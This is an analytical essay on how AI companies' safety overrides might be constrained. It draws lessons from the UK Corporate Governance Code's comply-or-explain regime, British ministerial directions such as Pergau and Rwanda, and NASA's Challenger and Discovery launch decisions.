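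Even if the threat of removal changes guardians' behaviour, it may discourage the wrong decisions. In an invented example, investors will remove trustees who cost them more than $20 billion, and the trustees are considering two pauses in AI development. One would cost $2 billion and prevent a minor harm, while the other would cost $50 billion and prevent a disaster. The threat discourages only the second pause, because it depends on what a decision costs investors and not on whether the trustees are right. Fried and Reiter concede that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little. They answer that investors would support a necessary pause, but this assumes that investors recognise the danger in time. Before a disaster, experts may disagree about how likely it is, and investors have a financial reason to believe the more reassuring ones.

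Fried and Reiter also wrote before Anthropic's share sale gave its founders a majority of the general vote. Their argument relies on investors using the override to protect their money, so it is weaker if the founders are the main threat to the trustees.

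## The UK Corporate Governance Code: three decades of comply or explain

Fried and Reiter's case for an override depends on investors being able to tell justified decisions from unjustified ones. Britain has asked investors to make a similar judgment since 1992. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, a company listed in London may depart from a recommended practice if it publishes its reasons, and its shareholders decide whether those reasons are good enough. One study alone examined more than 1,500 such departures, so there is much better evidence on comply or explain than on any AI company's override provision.

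The Code covers how boards work and has little to do with product safety, but many of its provisions check the chief executive's power. They recommend that someone else chair the board, that at least half of the directors other than the chair be independent of management, and that committees of independent directors set executives' pay and oversee the audit. A company that departs from one of these provisions usually leaves its executives with weaker oversight than the Code recommends.

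### Who writes the rules and who judges the reasons

Scandals at companies such as the bank BCCI and Robert Maxwell's media group led to calls for stricter regulation of directors. The London Stock Exchange, the accountancy profession and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which is formally a private body, set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury. Its 1992 code had 19 provisions and filled two pages. The code grew to 48 provisions in 1998 and 55 in 2014, before the FRC cut it to 41 in 2018 (Cheffins and Reddy, *Thirty Years and Done*, 2022). Nearly 100 countries have followed Britain in adopting codes. The latest version, the 2024 Code, took effect in January 2025, except for a stricter provision on risk management and internal controls, which took effect a year later.

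The FRC writes the Code, but the UK Listing Rules require companies to explain departures from it, as HSF Kramer's *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting* notes. The Financial Conduct Authority, a government regulator, issues those rules. Companies must also describe how they apply the Code's broader principles.

Neither body decides whether a company's reasons justify its departure. A shareholder who finds them weak can question the board, sell the shares or vote against the directors, who should all stand for re-election every year. Writing and publishing a reason takes little effort, so any serious deterrent to departing has to come from the shareholders' reaction.

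### More compliance, few real explanations

The most detailed study of the early years is *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005). It followed 245 non-financial companies from the FTSE 350, an index of large London-listed companies, between December 1998 and June 2004, when the Code was called the Combined Code. The researchers checked eight provisions in each of 1,286 annual reports.

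Average compliance with each provision rose from 76.7% to 91.4%. The share of companies that departed from at least one of the eight provisions fell from more than 90% at the start to 44% by 2004. But companies gave no reason for 17% of departures, although the rules required one, and this share barely changed until near the end of the period.

Companies explained most of the other departures in terms that any company could have used. Rentokil Initial defended its directors' long contracts in 1998 as "in the best interests of the company". A year later Reuters called the appointment of a senior independent director "unnecessary at present". Faure-Grimaud and his co-authors counted an explanation as specific only if it contained verifiable facts about the company's circumstances. For most provisions, roughly two departures in ten had a specific explanation, six had a general one and two had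 none. The count of specific explanations is generous, because the researchers did not assess whether the reasons made business sense.

Companies rarely improved a poor explanation, and most repeated it each year until they complied. The later journal version, *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), again reports rising compliance and frequent use of standard explanations, and discusses problems of monitoring and enforcement.

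### Could a shareholder test the explanation?

In 2001 Mr Wilson was both chairman and chief executive of the housebuilder Wilson Bowden. The Code recommended clearly dividing responsibilities at the top of a company so that no individual had "unfettered powers of decision". In the explanation that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues quote, the board said it considered the Code's requirements satisfied and that combining the roles did "not work to the disadvantage of the Company or its shareholders".

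A shareholder could not have tested this explanation, and the company could have reprinted it every year whatever had happened. Its only factual claim is that the board, which Wilson chaired, held an opinion. It gives no reason for one person to hold both jobs, names no independent director who could challenge him, and sets no date for reviewing the arrangement.

The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) says a good explanation should describe the background, give a convincing rationale, consider the risks and how the company is reducing them, and state whether and when the company intends to comply. It should also be understandable and persuasive. Wilson Bowden's sentence is easy to understand but meets none of the other criteria.

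The FRC's model of a good explanation comes from Rolls-Royce. The Code recommends that the head of a pay committee have served on one for at least 12 months. Irene Dorner took over the Rolls-Royce committee in January 2020 after only five months as a member, because her predecessor had left the board. The company gave the dates, reported that she had attended six of the committee's meetings and described her earlier work in human resources. Shareholders could check most of this, and Dorner would have the recommended experience within seven months.

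That departure was easy to explain because it was brief and had an innocent cause. A lasting departure that benefits a powerful person is harder to justify, and companies still do it badly. In its 2026 guidance, the FRC criticises vague explanations for chairs who were not independent when appointed. One company wrote that its non-executive directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively", which is no easier to test than Wilson Bowden's claim.

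### Do shareholders act on what they read?

Faure-Grimaud and his co-authors used share returns to test whether investors paid attention. They compared companies that complied fully or gave specific explanations for their departures with companies that departed and gave a general explanation or none. Shares in the first group returned about 5% a year more than those in the second, and over 12% more when the comparison was between companies of similar size and valuation.

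If investors had treated a poor explanation as a warning, they would have sold those shares early, and the price would have fallen until the shares offered a normal return. The large gap suggests that they did not. However, the period was short and the researchers did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, so the 12% figure is probably less reliable than the general finding.

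The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions, had no non-executive directors or audit committee, and explained itself poorly or not at all. Shareholders apparently did not object while the business did well. In July 2004, after taking over a rival, Safeway, it issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and three more soon followed. Shareholders then put pressure on Morrison, which appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September.

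*Comply or Explain* (MacNeil and Li, 2006) found a similar pattern among FTSE 100 companies that repeatedly departed from the Code. Investors seemed more tolerant of departures when the share price had performed well, perhaps because checking a price is easier than comparing two ways of running a board. MacNeil and Li call the link "prima facie", meaning it holds on first inspection. Because they studied companies that kept departing from the Code, their paper can't easily show what happened to those that gave in early. Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, who later studied explanations in more detail, call the paper's examination of companies' statements unsystematic.

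If MacNeil and Li are right, a company faces the smallest penalty for departing from the Code when it is doing well. That may be tolerable for rules that protect shareholders' money, although Morrison's investors acted only after they had lost some of it. It suits safety rules poorly, because a company can take growing risks for years while its profits rise.

### A comparison with Germany

Germany adopted its own code in 2002. *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'* (Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2009) compared 708 departures from the two codes in statements that large British and German companies published in 2006.

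| | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Companies studied | 129 | 128 |
| Provisions in the code | 48 | 82 |
| Companies in full compliance | 52% | 14% |
| Average departures per company | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Explanations that gave no reason and described no alternative | 15% | 39% |
| Explanations that gave an empty reason | 9% | 9% |

An empty reason is presented as an explanation but doesn't explain why the company departed from a provision. The photo company CeWe Color, for example, said it was departing from a provision because it intended to keep its existing practice.

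German law required companies to disclose a departure but not to justify it, although the code recommended an explanation. A higher share of German disclosures gave no reason, which suggests that a legal duty to give reasons makes companies more likely to give them. The duty made little difference to how many of the reasons were empty. The comparison has other weaknesses. The German code was ten years younger than the British one, and the German companies were much smaller on average.

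Seidl and his co-authors think ownership also mattered. In Britain, large financial institutions owned shares in many companies and had the money and motive to monitor them. More of the German companies had a controlling family or another dominant shareholder, who could learn the company's reasons for departing from the code privately and might prefer to keep them from others. The researchers conclude that comply or explain "requires powerful external monitors".

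### The latest British figures

Each year the FRC reads the annual reports of 100 companies that follow the Code. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) shows that 73 companies disclosed at least one departure from the Code in 2022, 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. In November 2026 the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) put the number at 39, in the first review under the 2024 Code. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence and length of service, and annual reviews of the board's performance.

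The sharp fall in 2024 was largely due to one provision, which recommends that executives' pension contributions be in line with those of other staff. According to the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024), companies had gradually been able to move away from contracts that broke it. By 2025 only three companies in the sample still had to explain a departure.

The 14-point rise in 2026 is harder to interpret because both the Code and the companies in the sample had changed. If the two samples were random, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the increase is probably real but could be anywhere from about 1 to 27 points.

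The FRC found some clear explanations in 2026 but judged the overall quality inconsistent and in need of improvement. It did not publish what share were good. In 2012 an annual survey by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton found that half of the FTSE 350 reported full compliance. A third of the rest explained their departures in less than meaningful detail, according to *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012). The 2012 result appears better than that of the early 2000s, when about eight departures in ten had a general explanation or none, but the 2012 survey checked for detail, which is easier for companies to provide than verifiable facts.

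All these figures depend on companies reporting their departures honestly. In its March 2026 guidance, the FRC says that several companies claimed full compliance but did not disclose a clear departure. These companies in effect bypassed their shareholders, who could not judge the reasons for departures they did not know about.

### Deterrence, box-ticking or cheap rules

High compliance could mean that the duty to explain deters companies from departing from the Code. The best evidence for this comes from rules that cost executives money. The Combined Code recommended directors' contracts of a year or less, whereas the Cadbury code had allowed three years. A shorter contract reduces what a company must pay a director it dismisses. Compliance with this provision rose from 35% to 80% in the study by Faure-Grimaud and colleagues. The later change in executive pensions also supports this explanation.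 But the study had no comparison group of companies outside the Code, and associations of insurers and pension funds were pressing companies on contracts at the same time.

Other provisions seem to have been easy to follow. By 2004, 98% of the companies in that study met the recommendation that at least a third of directors be non-executives. In the comparison with Germany, all 129 British companies complied with 20 of the 48 provisions. Cheffins and Reddy argue that most of the Code's norms are now so widely accepted that the Code adds few direct benefits. The German figures also fit the idea that companies comply when it is easy, since companies there resisted the provisions that affected their managers' own money. About 55% would not publish each top manager's pay, and 43% rejected a suitable deductible on liability insurance, which would have made managers pay part of a claim themselves.

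Companies may also comply just to avoid an argument. Cheffins and Reddy blame investors who prefer full compliance, which they say pushes companies into arrangements that may not suit them. The FRC (2026) largely agrees, acknowledging that many investors and advisers are suspicious of departures from the Code, and that companies therefore declare full compliance even where another approach would serve their shareholders better. ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, describes its own work differently. In *The FRC's Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting*, Inchley writes that ISS often bases its recommendations on the quality of a company's explanation.

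The early study found that companies with poor explanations moved to full compliance faster than companies with specific ones. The researchers concluded that investors were demanding compliance rather than better explanations. But the finding could also mean that a good explanation gave a company some protection, which is how the system should work. Alternatively, companies with a real reason to depart from the Code may have resisted the pressure for longer.

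The three readings probably apply to different provisions. The rules on contracts and pensions changed what some companies did, while many other rules required little that large companies were not already doing. The evidence for box-ticking suggests that investors often penalise a departure without weighing the reason for it. If so, companies face much the same small penalty whatever their reasons, which discourages useful departures as well as harmful ones.

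### When a departure is better governance

The FRC calls an explanation "evidence of better governance than tick box compliance", especially where a provision does not suit the company. For example, a new board may need time to choose a senior independent director and could choose worse if rushed. The share returns give this view some support, because companies that departed from the Code and gave specific explanations performed about as well as companies that complied. Departing was therefore not in itself a sign of bad management.

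Open refusal can also correct a bad rule. The Code used to keep board chairs off the committee that sets executives' pay. Seidl and his colleagues report that companies persistently refused to comply, and that the Code's drafters came to accept that chairs could properly sit on the committee. The drafters changed the Code in 2006. If companies had complied without believing in the rule, or quietly ignored it, the drafters would have had less reason to reconsider.

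Critics propose opposite reforms. Faure-Grimaud and his co-authors suggest making a provision compulsory where unexplained departures outnumber well-explained ones, as they did for three of the eight provisions. MacNeil and Li think the benefits of flexibility are overstated and that the Code could become part of ordinary company law. Cheffins and Reddy would abolish the Code and require companies only to describe their arrangements, without measuring them against a recommended standard. The government has dropped its planned Audit and Corporate Governance Reform Bill and intends to simplify company reporting, according to Simmons & Simmons' *UK Corporate Governance Update Spring 2026* (2026).

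### AI companies with few outside shareholders

The Wates Principles are a less demanding version of the Code for large private companies. According to Mondaq's *Corporate governance FRC review of corporate governance reporting by large private companies*, they follow an "apply and explain" approach, in which companies describe how they put broad principles into practice. An unlisted AI company could promise the same for its safety framework, or go further and explain each departure. But it would lack the large outside shareholders on whom the British system depends. If founders, staff and a few business partners own most of the shares, the people reading the explanation may have approved the departure themselves. A stock market listing would not fully solve this, since Anthropic's public investors can sell their shares but cannot outvote its founders.

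More outside shareholders might not help much either. Shareholders have a reason to care whether a chair is independent, because a badly run board can lose their money, but much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on other people. Cheffins and Reddy make the same objection to recent versions of the Code, which they say rely on shareholders to enforce rules meant to protect employees and other outsiders. Investors who forgave Morrison while its profits grew would probably forgive an AI company for skipping a safety test before a successful launch.

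Someone else would therefore have to judge the reasons. Meta must reply to its Oversight Board, and that board, the press and the public then judge its reasons. They can criticise a refusal but cannot vote against Meta's directors. Regulators have more power. British nuclear operators must send a regulator their reasons for rejecting safety advice, and AI companies that sign the EU's code must send one their reasons for deciding that a model's risk is acceptable.

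The studies are more directly useful as a guide to what an AI company should have to write. Suppose its framework requires an outside test before release, and it releases a model without one. If it says only that it remains confident in the model's safety, it has given the same kind of explanation as Wilson Bowden. It could instead say that the outside tester withdrew on 3 March, that its own staff then ran the same test, and that only 500 customers will have access until a new tester finishes on 30 April. A regulator could check each of those statements, and after 30 April anyone could ask for the result.

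Rules must also be clear enough for outsiders to recognise a departure. Anyone can see whether one person is both chair and chief executive, but it is much harder to tell whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, as OpenAI's framework requires. A company with a rule like that can nearly always claim to have complied, and so has nothing to explain. Some British companies have wrongly claimed full compliance even with the Code's more precise provisions.

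The timing of an explanation matters more for AI releases than for board structure. British companies explain departures from the Code in their annual reports, often months after the departure began. That is usually soon enough when one person is both chair and chief executive, because shareholders can still press the company to separate the jobs. But an AI company cannot take back a dangerous model once it has published it for anyone to download. Requiring an explanation could prevent such a release only if the company had to submit it beforehand to someone who could stop the release, and that person would then have something close to an approval right.

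## Overrides that must be signed: British ministers and a NASA launch

A British minister who wants to spend public money against the advice of the department's top official must first sign a written order. The government normally publishes the order along with the official's objection. In 2006, two senior officials at NASA, the US space agency, wrote "no-go" on the form approving a space shuttle launch, and the agency's head explained in public why he was launching anyway. Companies under the UK Corporate Governance Code often explain a departure from it months after it began, whereas the minister and the head of NASA had to put their decisions on record before acting.

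### How a ministerial direction works

In each government department, Parliament holds one official personally answerable for the spending. This accounting officer is usually the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, who must check significant proposals against four tests:

- **Regularity:** the department has the legal power and the budget to spend the money.
- **Propriety:** the spending meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's intentions.
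- **Value for money:** no alternative, including doing nothing, would be a better use of the money.
- **Feasibility:** the department can carry out the plan accurately, sustainably and on time.

If a proposal fails a test and the minister still wants it, the official must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction, and then obey it. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* (2016) explains that the minister then becomes responsible for the spending instead of the official. The head of the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, receives the papers and informs the Committee of Public Accounts, the MPs who question officials about waste.

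The official cannot block the project, because the minister can always sign. But the official benefits from objecting, which safety bodies rarely do. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told Slack (2012) that the letter protects permanent secretaries when they appear before a committee. An official who stays silent remains answerable if the project fails.

### The numbers and their peaks

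The Treasury's count for the 1990s appears in Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament. Later figures come from Slack and from Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021).

| Period | Directions | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999, year by year | 1, 2, 4, 1, 0, 5, 0, 2, 5, 5 | New government from 1997 |
| 2009 | 9 | Recession, bank rescues, election approaching |
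| 2010 | 5 | All before the May election |
| 2011–2014 | 0 | Spending cuts |
| 2018 | 7 | Preparations for Brexit |
| 2019 | 5 | Preparations for Brexit |
| 2020 | 19 | COVID-19 |

The earliest figures may be too low because, according to Hansard (1999), departments had to tell the Treasury only about directions on propriety and regularity until December 1994. Most directions concern value for money. Slack counted five directions in 1992, one more than the Treasury did.

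The peaks mostly reflect unusual events. In 2009 ministers were spending to revive the economy, and the return on such spending is hard to prove. The car scrappage scheme and a scheme to insure banks against losses together led to three directions. Officials also expected a change of government and wanted protection from awkward questions afterwards. In 2020 most directions concerned support for businesses, which ministers wanted to pay out faster than officials could check for waste. The business secretary alone issued seven for pandemic policies, according to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2021* (2021). The numbers then fell quickly, and a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2021) lists only two directions between October 2020 and mid-November 2021.

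The four years without directions are harder to explain. Slack suggested in 2012 that falling budgets left officials with less to object to. But the Institute for Government pointed out that reviewers had given 31 of 191 major government projects one of their two worst ratings, while the permanent secretaries responsible had implicitly endorsed every one as feasible and good value.

Officials also object more readily to small sums than to large ones. The National Audit Office counted 62 directions between 1990 and 2015, and about half concerned less than £20 million, while the average major project cost £2.6 billion. No official asked for a direction on the NHS's £11.4 billion computer programme, or on FiReControl, a failed plan for regional fire service control rooms that wasted at least £469 million. Perhaps a single grant is easier to judge than a project whose benefits lie years ahead.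 To object to a large project, an official who has spent years running it would also have to condemn their own work.

The published list is also incomplete. Since 2011 the government has published directions by default, but it can keep one confidential and show it only to the chairs of two parliamentary committees. Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026) records that an MP asked the Treasury in February 2026 whether there had been any confidential directions since July 2024. The minister replied the following month that the government does not publish that information. The government can also publish a direction late. Prospect's *No minister* describes one from March 2020, in which Boris Johnson told an official not to settle an adviser's unfair dismissal claim. The public learned of it nine months later, around the time the government settled the claim anyway.

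### The Pergau dam

In 1991 Tim Lankester ran the Overseas Development Administration, which managed British aid. He objected to paying for a hydroelectric dam at Pergau in Malaysia because his economists estimated that it would cost £100 million more than necessary. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, found that Margaret Thatcher had promised the money to Malaysia's prime minister in 1988. Hurd thought Britain should keep its word, consulted the new prime minister, John Major, and signed the direction to fund the dam.

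The public knew nothing about the direction until the National Audit Office revealed it in 1993. Journalists and MPs then discovered that the original offer had been linked to an arms deal, contrary to British aid policy. A campaign group, the World Development Movement, took the government to court, and the judges ruled that aid for such an uneconomic project was unlawful.

Hurd suffered a public defeat but remained foreign secretary until 1995. He wrote in his memoirs that he had been wrong to act so quickly, and that calling a meeting and asking for the papers would probably have revealed the arms link. Signing had carried little risk for him at the time, since he had no reason to expect that anyone outside the government would read the letter. After the scandal, the government decided to make directions public and to send all of them to the National Audit Office.

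Lankester's objection did not protect him completely. He told Slack that a direction "doesn't let you off", because the committee still criticised his department for mishandling other parts of the project. His objection on cost had also missed the project's most serious problem, and he concluded that he should have objected on grounds of propriety too.

### Kids Company

Kids Company, a London charity for vulnerable young people, received £42 million in grants from seven government departments over 15 years. Officials worried about its finances for more than a decade but did not ask for a direction until June 2015. The Cabinet Office's accounting officer then advised that another £3 million would probably be poor value, but two ministers, Oliver Letwin and Matthew Hancock, ordered him to pay it. They argued that a restructuring plan offered a last chance to save the charity, which closed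 shortly after receiving the money.

The Committee of Public Accounts aimed much of its criticism at the officials, who it said had "failed to stand up to ministers" for years. Two months earlier, the same accounting officer had considered asking for a direction on a £4.3 million payment and decided against it. Letwin and Hancock had to defend their decision in public, but neither lost his job over it.

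In 2021 a High Court judge found that the charity's restructuring would probably have succeeded if unfounded allegations of abuse had not driven donors away. The ministers' hope was therefore more reasonable than it looked in the weeks after the charity closed, though the official could still have been right that the grant was a bad risk.

### The Rwanda asylum scheme

In April 2022 the Conservative government announced that it would send some asylum seekers who crossed the Channel in small boats to Rwanda. The scheme would be expensive, so its value depended on whether it deterred others from crossing. Matthew Rycroft, the Home Office's permanent secretary, wrote to the home secretary, Priti Patel, that there was not enough evidence of a deterrent effect to show value for money. Patel replied that nobody could model the effect precisely in advance and that waiting for proof would delay a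 policy that could save lives. The government published both letters within days of the announcement.

Patel's answer was a fair reply to the objection as Rycroft had put it. Rycroft had said only that nobody could show the scheme would work, not that it would fail. Ministers sometimes have to try policies whose effects are unknown, although a small trial would have tested this one more cheaply.

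Publication gave opponents a strong argument but did not stop the scheme. The UK Supreme Court ruled it unlawful in November 2023 because Rwanda was not safe for refugees. Parliament then passed a law declaring Rwanda safe, but a new Labour government cancelled the scheme in July 2024 and put its cost at £700 million. Only four people, all volunteers, had gone to Rwanda. Patel had left the Home Office in September 2022, when the prime minister changed, and the direction does not seem to have contributed to her departure.

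### Do directions deter ministers or protect everyone?

None of these ministers is known to have lost office because of a direction, and Prospect concludes that ministers rarely suffer even when a direction turns out to be a mistake. In the simple model of an executive's decision, publishing a direction makes exposure almost certain, but exposure does most ministers little harm. It may even help a minister whose supporters like to see civil servants overruled.

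Any deterrent effect probably comes earlier, in private. Durrant (2021), writing for the Institute for Government, says that ministers who are warned about poor value or feasibility normally choose another option. This is plausible, but the Treasury told the National Audit Office that it kept no record of cases in which an official raised concerns but did not ask for a direction. Nobody can therefore compare the plans ministers dropped with those they signed for.

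In 2015 the British government came close to needing a direction to sell its 40% stake in the train operator Eurostar. After the first bids, the Treasury's accounting officer was not convinced that the sale was good value and had to decide whether he would need one. His staff set up a panel to challenge the plan and prepared fuller assessments, which satisfied him, and the stake sold for £585.1 million. The National Audit Office later examined the sale and judged it good value, which suggests that the staff had not simply produced paperwork to avoid an embarrassing letter. The possibility of a direction had led to better checks, although the public saw nothing at the time.

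The threat works only if officials are willing to carry it out. The National Audit Office found that they often lacked the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because doing so could damage their careers. Since October 2014 the prime minister has been able to choose permanent secretaries from a list of suitable candidates. In 2016 the transport department's permanent secretary insisted on a direction before putting more public money into the Garden Bridge, a planned footbridge across the Thames. He held firm after learning that he was causing "frustration" in the prime minister's office, and the bridge was never built, but a less secure official might have given way. Such anticipatory yielding would look the same in the published record as sensible spending.

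Many directions were never meant to be deterrents. A transport secretary required companies bidding to run trains in northern England to buy 120 new vehicles. His permanent secretary thought this was poor value under the Treasury's rules, which gave little weight to passengers' comfort. The minister thought that uncomfortable trains would hold back the region's economy, and voters could judge him for it. John Denham, who signed both directions that officials requested from him as communities secretary in 2010, argued that democracy has no point "if ministers are unable to make a judgment that civil servants are wrong". Francis Maude, a Conservative minister, told Slack he was surprised that officials had asked for so few directions.

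On this evidence, directions establish who is responsible better than they prevent bad decisions. They work best where a test has a clear answer. Benoit Guerin of the Institute for Government told Prospect that the system is good at keeping spending legal and within budget, but does less well on value for money and feasibility. Almost any official can defend a judgment that a doubtful project might succeed.

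The government has since made it harder for officials to keep quiet about their doubts. Accounting officers must now write an assessment of every project in the government's portfolio of major projects and publish a summary, according to *Public spending*, the official guidance. An official who doubts such a project must therefore either ask for a direction or sign a statement that it meets the tests.

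### The dissent that NASA's leaders never heard

A signed document can also conceal that someone objected. The space shuttle Challenger was due to launch from Florida on the morning of 28 January 1986, after a freezing night. The Utah company Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints relied on rubber rings to keep hot gas from escaping. Its engineers knew that the rings hardened in the cold. On a conference call with NASA the evening before the launch, they advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

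NASA's booster managers attacked the engineers' data. One said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. The company asked for a break and left the call. When the engineers repeated their objections, the most senior manager in the room told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the advice without asking the engineers to agree.

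NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a vice-president in Utah signed and faxed it. The fax recommended launching. It mentioned that cold would make the rings harder, but not that the engineers were opposed. NASA's booster managers considered the matter closed and did not mention it to the officials who made the final launch decision. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

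The presidential commission that investigated the accident thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Thiokol's managers had overridden their engineers, and NASA's booster managers had then kept the dispute from their own superiors. NASA had insisted on a signature, but the signed page recorded only the company's final position, whereas a British direction would have had the objection attached.

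### Two votes against Discovery

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Foam from the external fuel tank had struck its wing during launch, and the damaged shuttle broke up on its return, again killing seven people. The next flight, in 2005, also shed a large piece of foam. NASA removed the insulation that had come loose, but it had not yet redesigned the ice/frost ramps, which are smaller pieces of foam covering the brackets on the tank. Tests suggested that cracks could form beneath these ramps.

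In June 2006 NASA held a two-day review to decide whether Discovery was ready for its next flight, STS-121. About 250 people were in the room, with more in overflow rooms, according to NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), a transcript of the press conference that followed. Wayne Hale, who managed the shuttle programme, had put the ramps at the top of his risk chart. He thought the danger was too great for a programme manager to accept alone, so the decision went up to the agency's leaders.

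When the chair polled the review board, everyone voted to fly except the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese. The form they had to sign said they were "go" for flight. Each wrote above his signature that, from his own discipline's standpoint, he was "no-go" but did not object to the agency's decision to launch. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, approved a launch on 1 July.

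Griffin gave his reasons the same afternoon:

- Shuttles had flown 114 times with these ramps, and the ramps had not caused either of the two losses.
- A new design might shed more foam than the old one, and engineers needed data from a flight to improve it.
- Foam would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit. If it damaged the heat shield, the crew could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue.
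- NASA had about 16 flights left to finish the station before the shuttle retired in 2010. A delay now would mean more rushed launches later.

He accepted what he called a "programmatic risk", meaning that NASA might lose the vehicle and with it the whole shuttle programme. He said he would move to shut the programme down if that happened. He did not believe he was risking the crew.

O'Connor and Scolese confirmed most of this in a joint statement that NASA (2006) published two days later. They still wanted to redesign the ramps before flying, but they believed the crew could return safely. They wrote that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open". Their agreement about the crew made the override much easier to justify, but it also made their position slightly odd. One reporter asked how to explain to a neighbour that two people had recommended against a flight they were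 content to see launch. Griffin answered that they were paid to judge this flight and he was paid to weigh it against the whole programme.

Griffin's argument about the crew depended on the astronauts finding any damage, reaching the station and waiting there for rescue. The station could support them for about 82 days, and the shuttle Atlantis could launch within about 47 days of a call for help, which left a reasonable margin. But NASA did not expect to fit new ramps until the autumn at the earliest, so a rescue in August would have used another tank with the same doubtful foam. Griffin also mentioned Russian spacecraft as an option.

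The argument about the schedule deserves some suspicion, because pressure to launch on time had contributed to earlier accidents. Griffin had a legitimate aim, to avoid worse pressure in 2009 and 2010, but an administrator can use the same argument to justify every launch.

### What a safe landing can show

Discovery lifted off on 4 July, after a delay for bad weather, and landed safely on 17 July. This one success is very little evidence that Griffin was right and his advisers were too cautious, because a small risk is unlikely to cause an accident on any single flight.

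Suppose that Griffin's supporters put the chance of losing the shuttle at 1% and his critics put it at 5%. (These numbers are invented.) A safe flight has a 99% chance of happening if the supporters are right, and a 95% chance if the critics are. Someone who thought the two views equally likely before the launch should, after the landing, give the supporters' view a probability of

**0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) = 0.51**

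The flight moved that person from 50% to 51%. A loss would have been much stronger evidence, moving the same person to 83% in the critics' favour, but it could still have been bad luck after a reasonable decision.

The 114 earlier flights are better evidence, though weaker than Griffin implied. If the ramps posed the same risk on every flight, 114 flights without a loss from that cause would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to 2.6% per flight. At that rate, the chance of a loss would be about 8% over three more flights and about 34% over 16. Griffin proposed only a few flights with the old ramps, so the record supported his plan better than it would have supported keeping them until 2010.

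Hot gas had damaged the rubber rings on several flights before Challenger, and shuttles had shed foam for years before Columbia. Each safe landing made these problems look more acceptable to NASA. A fairer test of Griffin's decision is whether he knew about the objections, had good answers to them and was prepared to act on new information. By that test he did well and the managers who approved Challenger's launch did badly, regardless of how either flight ended.

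### What the signature changes

| | Ministerial direction | Challenger, 1986 | Discovery, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew of the objection | Minister, auditor and Parliament; usually the public | Thiokol and some NASA managers | NASA's leaders and, the same day, the public |
| What the signed record contained | The objection and the minister's order | A recommendation to launch | Both "no-go" positions |
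| Who was answerable | The minister | Disputed afterwards | The administrator |
| What happened to the objector | Usually stays, perhaps at some cost to their career | McDonald lost his role for a time | Both stayed |

The most valuable effect of a signed override is a record of what the decision-maker was told and how strongly his advisers objected. Griffin could not have claimed afterwards that nobody had warned him, and O'Connor and Scolese could not have overstated their opposition to the launch. OpenAI's framework does not require a comparable record when its chief executive overrules his safety advisers.

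A written objection also has to reach someone who can act on it. Hurd's direction was in the files for two years before an auditor found it. NASA's leaders heard the objections to Discovery's launch two weeks beforehand, while they could still change the date. The crew, who had the most at stake, also had time to learn what the safety chief thought of their spacecraft.

Signing for an override makes one person answerable, but it can also make the override more comfortable. An official who has a direction from a minister can carry out a bad policy with a clear conscience, and the minister can say that the official followed the proper procedure. Griffin was open about this division of labour, telling reporters that "advisors advise" and the administrator decides. If he had needed the consent of O'Connor, his safety chief, he would have had to delay the flight or persuade O'Connor to change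 his vote, in which case the public might have seen a unanimous decision and not known about the disagreement.

Recorded dissent also gives objectors an alternative to resigning. Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned over the Taser drone and had no say in the company's later products. Lankester ran another government department after Pergau. O'Connor remained NASA's safety chief for another five years, and Scolese later became the agency's acting head. They could object again, and their colleagues had seen that a "no-go" did not end a career.

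This protection depends heavily on the person who does the overruling. Griffin called both men valued friends and praised their technical judgment, but a different administrator could have replaced them. After McDonald told the presidential commission about the engineers' objections, Thiokol took away his responsibilities and restored him only when members of Congress protested. He then led the redesign of the booster joints. British permanent secretaries have more formal protection than a contractor's engineer, but they too can lose their jobs. Bryer (2026), in *The ministerial-civil service relations reset hasn’t gone to plan*, describes how the government sacked the Foreign Office's permanent secretary, Olly Robbins. The dispute was unrelated to a direction, but other permanent secretaries may remember his sacking when they consider asking a minister to sign one.

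## Trials that made people justify an override

An experiment can show whether people decide differently when they have to give reasons, by requiring reasons from some people and not others. Ministers' directions and explanations in company reports can't show this. Researchers have run such experiments with doctors, and a change in Kentucky law allowed a similar comparison with judges. These doctors and judges could all depart from expert guidance, and researchers could count how often they did. But none of them was an executive overruling a safety body, and most had far less to gain from an override.

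### A written reason for an antibiotic

Antibiotics do not help with colds, flu or most acute bronchitis, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Earlier campaigns mostly tried to teach doctors the guidelines. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the published plan for a large US trial, points out that teaching may achieve little if doctors already know the guidelines and depart from them for other reasons.

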